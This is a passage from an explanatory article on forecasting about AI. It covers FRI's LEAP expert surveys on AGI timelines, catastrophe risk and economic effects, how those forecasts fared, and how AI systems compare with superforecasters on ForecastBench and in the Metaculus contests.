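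Readers of the announcement found two problems. Panellists had judged which scenario would be the closest match, and "rapid" could be the closest match even if AI didn't do everything in its description. More seriously, the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was.

The two can differ widely. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while giving almost no chance that most of the panel will pick it. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will pick it and a 77% chance that nobody will could also answer 23%. FRI accepted both criticisms and changed its wording. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

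### When experts expect AGI

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, FRI also used the panel as judge but asked for a true probability, the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

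In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century that AGI exists. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so the 2050 figure is easy to misread. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their even-odds date would fall between the two. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

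In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. By 2026 they expected slightly faster progress than the experts, both toward AGI and on a METR test that measures the length of tasks AI can handle by how long a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public.

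FRI also repeated a Wave 1 question about how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the shift.

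### Asking about catastrophe again

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered the XPT's subject again, with questions about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert forecasts of such a catastrophe caused by AI, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
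|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' forecasts with no scenario attached were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The LEAP question covers a disaster of the same size as the XPT's, but the forecasts are hard to compare. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. That is higher than the LEAP experts' forecast for a world of rapid progress. Because LEAP's panel is a different group of people, including many economists and policy researchers, its lower forecast does not show that experts have become less worried.

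It is also harder to establish whether AI caused the deaths than to count them. FRI describes the event in one place as "directly caused by AI" and in another as "AI-related". A pandemic that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help might fit the second description but not the first. Some panellists said AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

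These forecasts also give a rough idea of how much a surprise about AI progress should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone shares the experts' median views, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% after seeing AI beat expectations. Their forecast of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%, so even this very large change of mind about speed would not quite double the risk.

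Panellists thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' low forecasts of extinction in 2022 evidently did not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. Exact wording makes it possible to score a forecast, but it can exclude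 events similar to the one people had in mind.

The next wave, in June and July, covered AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat either way.

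### Disagreement about the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Tetlock, examined why experts disagree about growth and jobs. Experts could disagree about how soon highly capable AI will arrive or about what will happen once it does. For example, if two economists both gave rapid progress a 20% chance, but one thought it would bring growth of 3% a year and the other 10%, their overall forecasts would differ by 1.4 percentage points. Karger and colleagues found that most of the actual disagreement was about AI's effects. Under rapid progress, experts typically expected growth of around 4% a year and a fall in the share of adults working or seeking work from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. The dispute over extinction is similar, with more agreement about the technology than about its consequences.

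### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI has already passed several of LEAP's forecasts and come close to another. In Wave 4, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. As a reader of FRI's post pointed out, the test was small, and GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. In Wave 8, experts expected AI to handle tasks of 3 hours 24 minutes on METR's test, at the 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes before that survey closed.

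The largest errors were in mathematics. The median expert in LEAP's early waves expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd adds that in the same month AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, although formal validation could take several years. A year earlier, the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had given a median chance of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a feat of this kind was about 2054.

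Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. He finds that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd also reports his own mistakes, including giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

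Early scoring exaggerates the pattern of underestimation. Events in 2026 can prove a forecast for 2030 too low, but they can't prove it too high until 2030, so the first forecasts to be settled will tend to be underestimates. Some forecasts were too low even when scored on their due date. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

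A different group did much better over one year. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
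| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The short period probably helped, but it does not explain everything. These forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP's panel, forecast 32% for a year later. The AI Digest group followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group chosen that way would have done badly if progress had slowed.

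They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. An older analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, likewise found that people underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

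Epoch AI also compared the people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group had forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

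## Measuring how well AI systems forecast (2023–2026)

While FRI was asking people for forecasts about AI, Tetlock was helping to test how well AI could forecast. The tests used large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, such as GPT and Claude.

### Two early studies

The first results were poor. In a 2023 tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Human forecasts become more accurate when combined, so Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and two colleagues, one of them Tetlock, tried combining machine forecasts in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). They gave twelve LLMs 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, on subjects from conflict in the Middle East to air quality in India. They put each question to each model three times and took the median of the answers. They compared this with the median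 forecast of the tournament's 925 human entrants.

Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that the machine crowd rivalled the human one. They found no statistically significant difference in their planned test, but with only 31 questions it could easily have missed one. A second, unplanned test ruled out a difference larger than a "medium" effect, by convention half a standard deviation, but a smaller and still useful human advantage remained possible. The models' forecasts were also skewed towards "yes", averaging above 50% although only about half of the events happened.

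Showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made their own forecasts 17 to 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models were not making the best use of the human median.

In January 2025 Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that the result was "a paradigm shift". In a remark that fits the evidence better, he also pointed out that the people in the comparison were "educated, reasonably numerate adults" and that LLMs had yet to beat superforecasters.

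The other early study, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), tested AI as an adviser. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, again including Tetlock, asked 991 people six forecasting questions and gave each person an AI assistant to consult. One assistant had instructions based on superforecasters' habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. Another had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group.

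Because the deliberately biased assistant also helped, the researchers could not credit the whole gain to good forecasting advice. People may have benefited from a more knowledgeable model, or from having any number to start from. The control group had neither, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. The study also had no group working without AI. One question produced extreme results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. That would suggest that good advice matters, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it is based on five questions.

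### How ForecastBench works

Both studies were small and ran once. ForecastBench, which FRI launched in 2024, is a continuous test with many more questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock, describe the original design in *ForecastBench*. The economist Ezra Karger leads the project and Tetlock advises it, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

The test now works like this:

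1. Every two weeks, software assembles 500 yes-or-no questions about the future.
2. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
3. The other half are dataset questions, which the software writes from templates using public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a particular month.
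4. AI systems submit a probability for each question. For dataset questions they give several, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.
5. Each night the software checks which questions have answers and updates the scores. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the total.

If a forecasting question is about an event that has not happened yet, the answer cannot be in a model's training data. When an LLM is asked in 2026 about a 2024 election, its training data may include the result. Asking only about events after the training cutoff date published by the developer may not prevent this, because the date can be inaccurate and later training can add newer information.

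Systems released at different times answer different questions, some much easier than others, so FRI uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. On market questions, FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, the market scores 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25, which is 0.11 better than the market, and one who said 30% scores 0.49, which is 0.13 worse. FRI then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, so the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

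Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together from everyone's scores. This lets FRI compare forecasters who never answered the same questions. In a hypothetical example, superforecasters beat model A by 0.04 in 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.03 a year later. FRI would then estimate that superforecasters are 0.01 better than model B. Each extra intermediate comparison adds uncertainty.

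The superforecasters' scores all come from one exercise in July 2024. Over nine days, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions from a set of 200, and could answer more if they wished. About halfway through, Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Each question received eight answers on average, and the median became the group's forecast.

In that first round, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, without adjustment for question difficulty. A sample of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Claude was given the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

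### From GPT-4 to a near tie

By October 2025 the gap between language models and superforecasters had narrowed. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

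Part of GPT-4.5's success did not reflect skill at forecasting. ForecastBench gave the model market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast matched the market price exactly. Markets are usually accurate, so a model can score well by copying them.

In February 2026 FRI published its LEAP panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Several superforecasters doubted that beating the score would mean much. One argued that with so many systems being tested, a system would eventually do it by luck.

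AI systems' scores caught up with those of superforecasters sooner than any of the three groups expected. Scott Alexander announced this in early July 2026 in a post titled *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) responded on 16 July with its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another LLM to weigh their reasoning. FRI could not statistically distinguish it, or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from the superforecasters.

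| System | One-sided p-value against superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value does not show that the two are equally accurate, because the test may have too little data to detect a real difference. For example, if a system's true disadvantage is as large as the typical random error in measuring it, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss that disadvantage about three times in four.

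FRI's p-values do not show that two forecasters are practically equal. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. The figures for xAI and Google DeepMind are also much weaker evidence of equality than Cassi's, since a p-value of 0.14 is still slight evidence that the superforecasters are more accurate.

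FRI cautioned that the superforecasters' answers were two years old, that the statistical link to them was weakening, and that the ranking could change as more questions were settled. It said the results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than beating them. But Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

Superforecasters and the best specialised AI systems continued to score about the same. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives them 68.9 and 68.8 respectively on FRI's newer scale, the Brier Index. That scale gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50%, and a score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. The public scored 62.8, and LLMs with no special tuning scored just over 61.

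### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its first complaint, in *Not So Fast*, was that FRI had compared improving AI systems with people's answers from July 2024. FRI accepts that this is a weakness. The difficulty adjustment corrects for differences in question difficulty, but it cannot show how well superforecasters would do today, especially now that they can use AI themselves.

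The adjustment can also make published scores confusing. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The market questions in the pool had become harder, which lowered everyone's score on the index.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", when its own research had shown that teams do better. This is only partly right, because they could talk to one another for about half of the nine days. But they could not update their forecasts as news arrived over the following months, which is a large part of how superforecasters normally work. On the other hand, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post noted that comparing one LLM with the median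 of a group favours the humans. This advantage matters less against Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. FRI values market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment replied that some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, are close to dataset questions. It prefers questions from people with decisions to make. At a Harvard conference in June 2026, Karger similarly argued that researchers should start with what policymakers want to know.

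### Copying the market

The last objection was that the leading systems might still be copying market prices. Four weeks later, Dominus (2026) tested this in *The Copier Line*, using more than 400,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for multiple testing.

Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their answers were due, but the test compared their forecasts with the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news. An entry that copied the earlier price would therefore tend to lose.

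Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had already singled them out. That argument holds for the superforecasters, but FRI had singled out Cassi because it was doing well on the same leaderboard, so luck may still account for part of Cassi's result.

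Cassi scored 76.6 on the Brier Index for market questions, higher than it could have scored by copying market prices alone. A forecaster who repeated the price shown would get about 70.9, and one who used the due-date price would get 72.3. The superforecasters, who had also seen the market prices and mentioned them in some of their written explanations, scored 75.6. Prices make far more difference to basic LLMs' scores. FRI's own test models scored 51.5 without them, little better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with them.

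These figures are not enough to tell who is better. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, and those 57 count for half of their overall score. Half of all market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for anyone to improve on the market.

Good Judgment's other evidence comes from the Financial Times, which compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI relied heavily on market prices and did as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better than both. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's had been below 90%. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, and raising a forecast from 92%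 to 100% improves its Brier score by just 0.0064 when the event happens. The test therefore supports the narrower point that this AI system did not correct the market's errors.

FRI promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. It was still collecting them when Harford wrote, and no results had appeared by early December.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

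| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring contest had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, according to Metaculus. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score. The teams might therefore have been equal, or the Pros' true lead might have been nearly five points. Even a five-point lead would be much smaller than the one the Pros had in mid-2025.

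The summer gap was smaller still, with a p-value of 0.935. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also found that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. The AI company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) warns that these are closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests, although he works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to the best humans.

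A cup ranking depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers. In summer 2025 one bot came 37th out of 551. The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of those it beat had answered fewer.

AI systems also have an advantage in how much research they can do. de Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He estimates that an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He once thought human judgement was essential to forecasting, but now suspects that people often use it because a full analysis would take too long.

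Tetlock's view had changed by June 2026, before FRI announced its result. At the Harvard conference he said AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans", and that it felt strange to spend so much time improving human judgement.

### Questions that remain untested

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary questions about whether something will happen within a few months. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. The question trees and cruxes that Tetlock and FRI use to study AI risk depend on such forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. FRI staff told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters and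 that they expected results from a new test within a few months.

The original ForecastBench included a related test, in which LLMs estimated the probability that two events would both happen. The best LLM scored 0.130. Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' score at 0.076 by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events as if the events were unrelated. This method probably understates human skill. The LLMs tested were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

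Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a correct conditional forecast could link their victory to a recession they did not cause. Researchers can't rerun the election to check whether the result made a difference, so FRI is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. These experiments would show whether AI can tell causation from correlation in a game, though the results may not carry over to the real world.

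Forecasters also predict AI progress poorly. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that it solved one in September. Good scores on questions about riots, elections and interest rates evidently did not carry over to questions about AI progress.

There are almost no results yet for long-range questions. ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it began in July 2024, so its first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027. Its first ten-year forecasts come due in 2034, when the models that made them will be ten years old.
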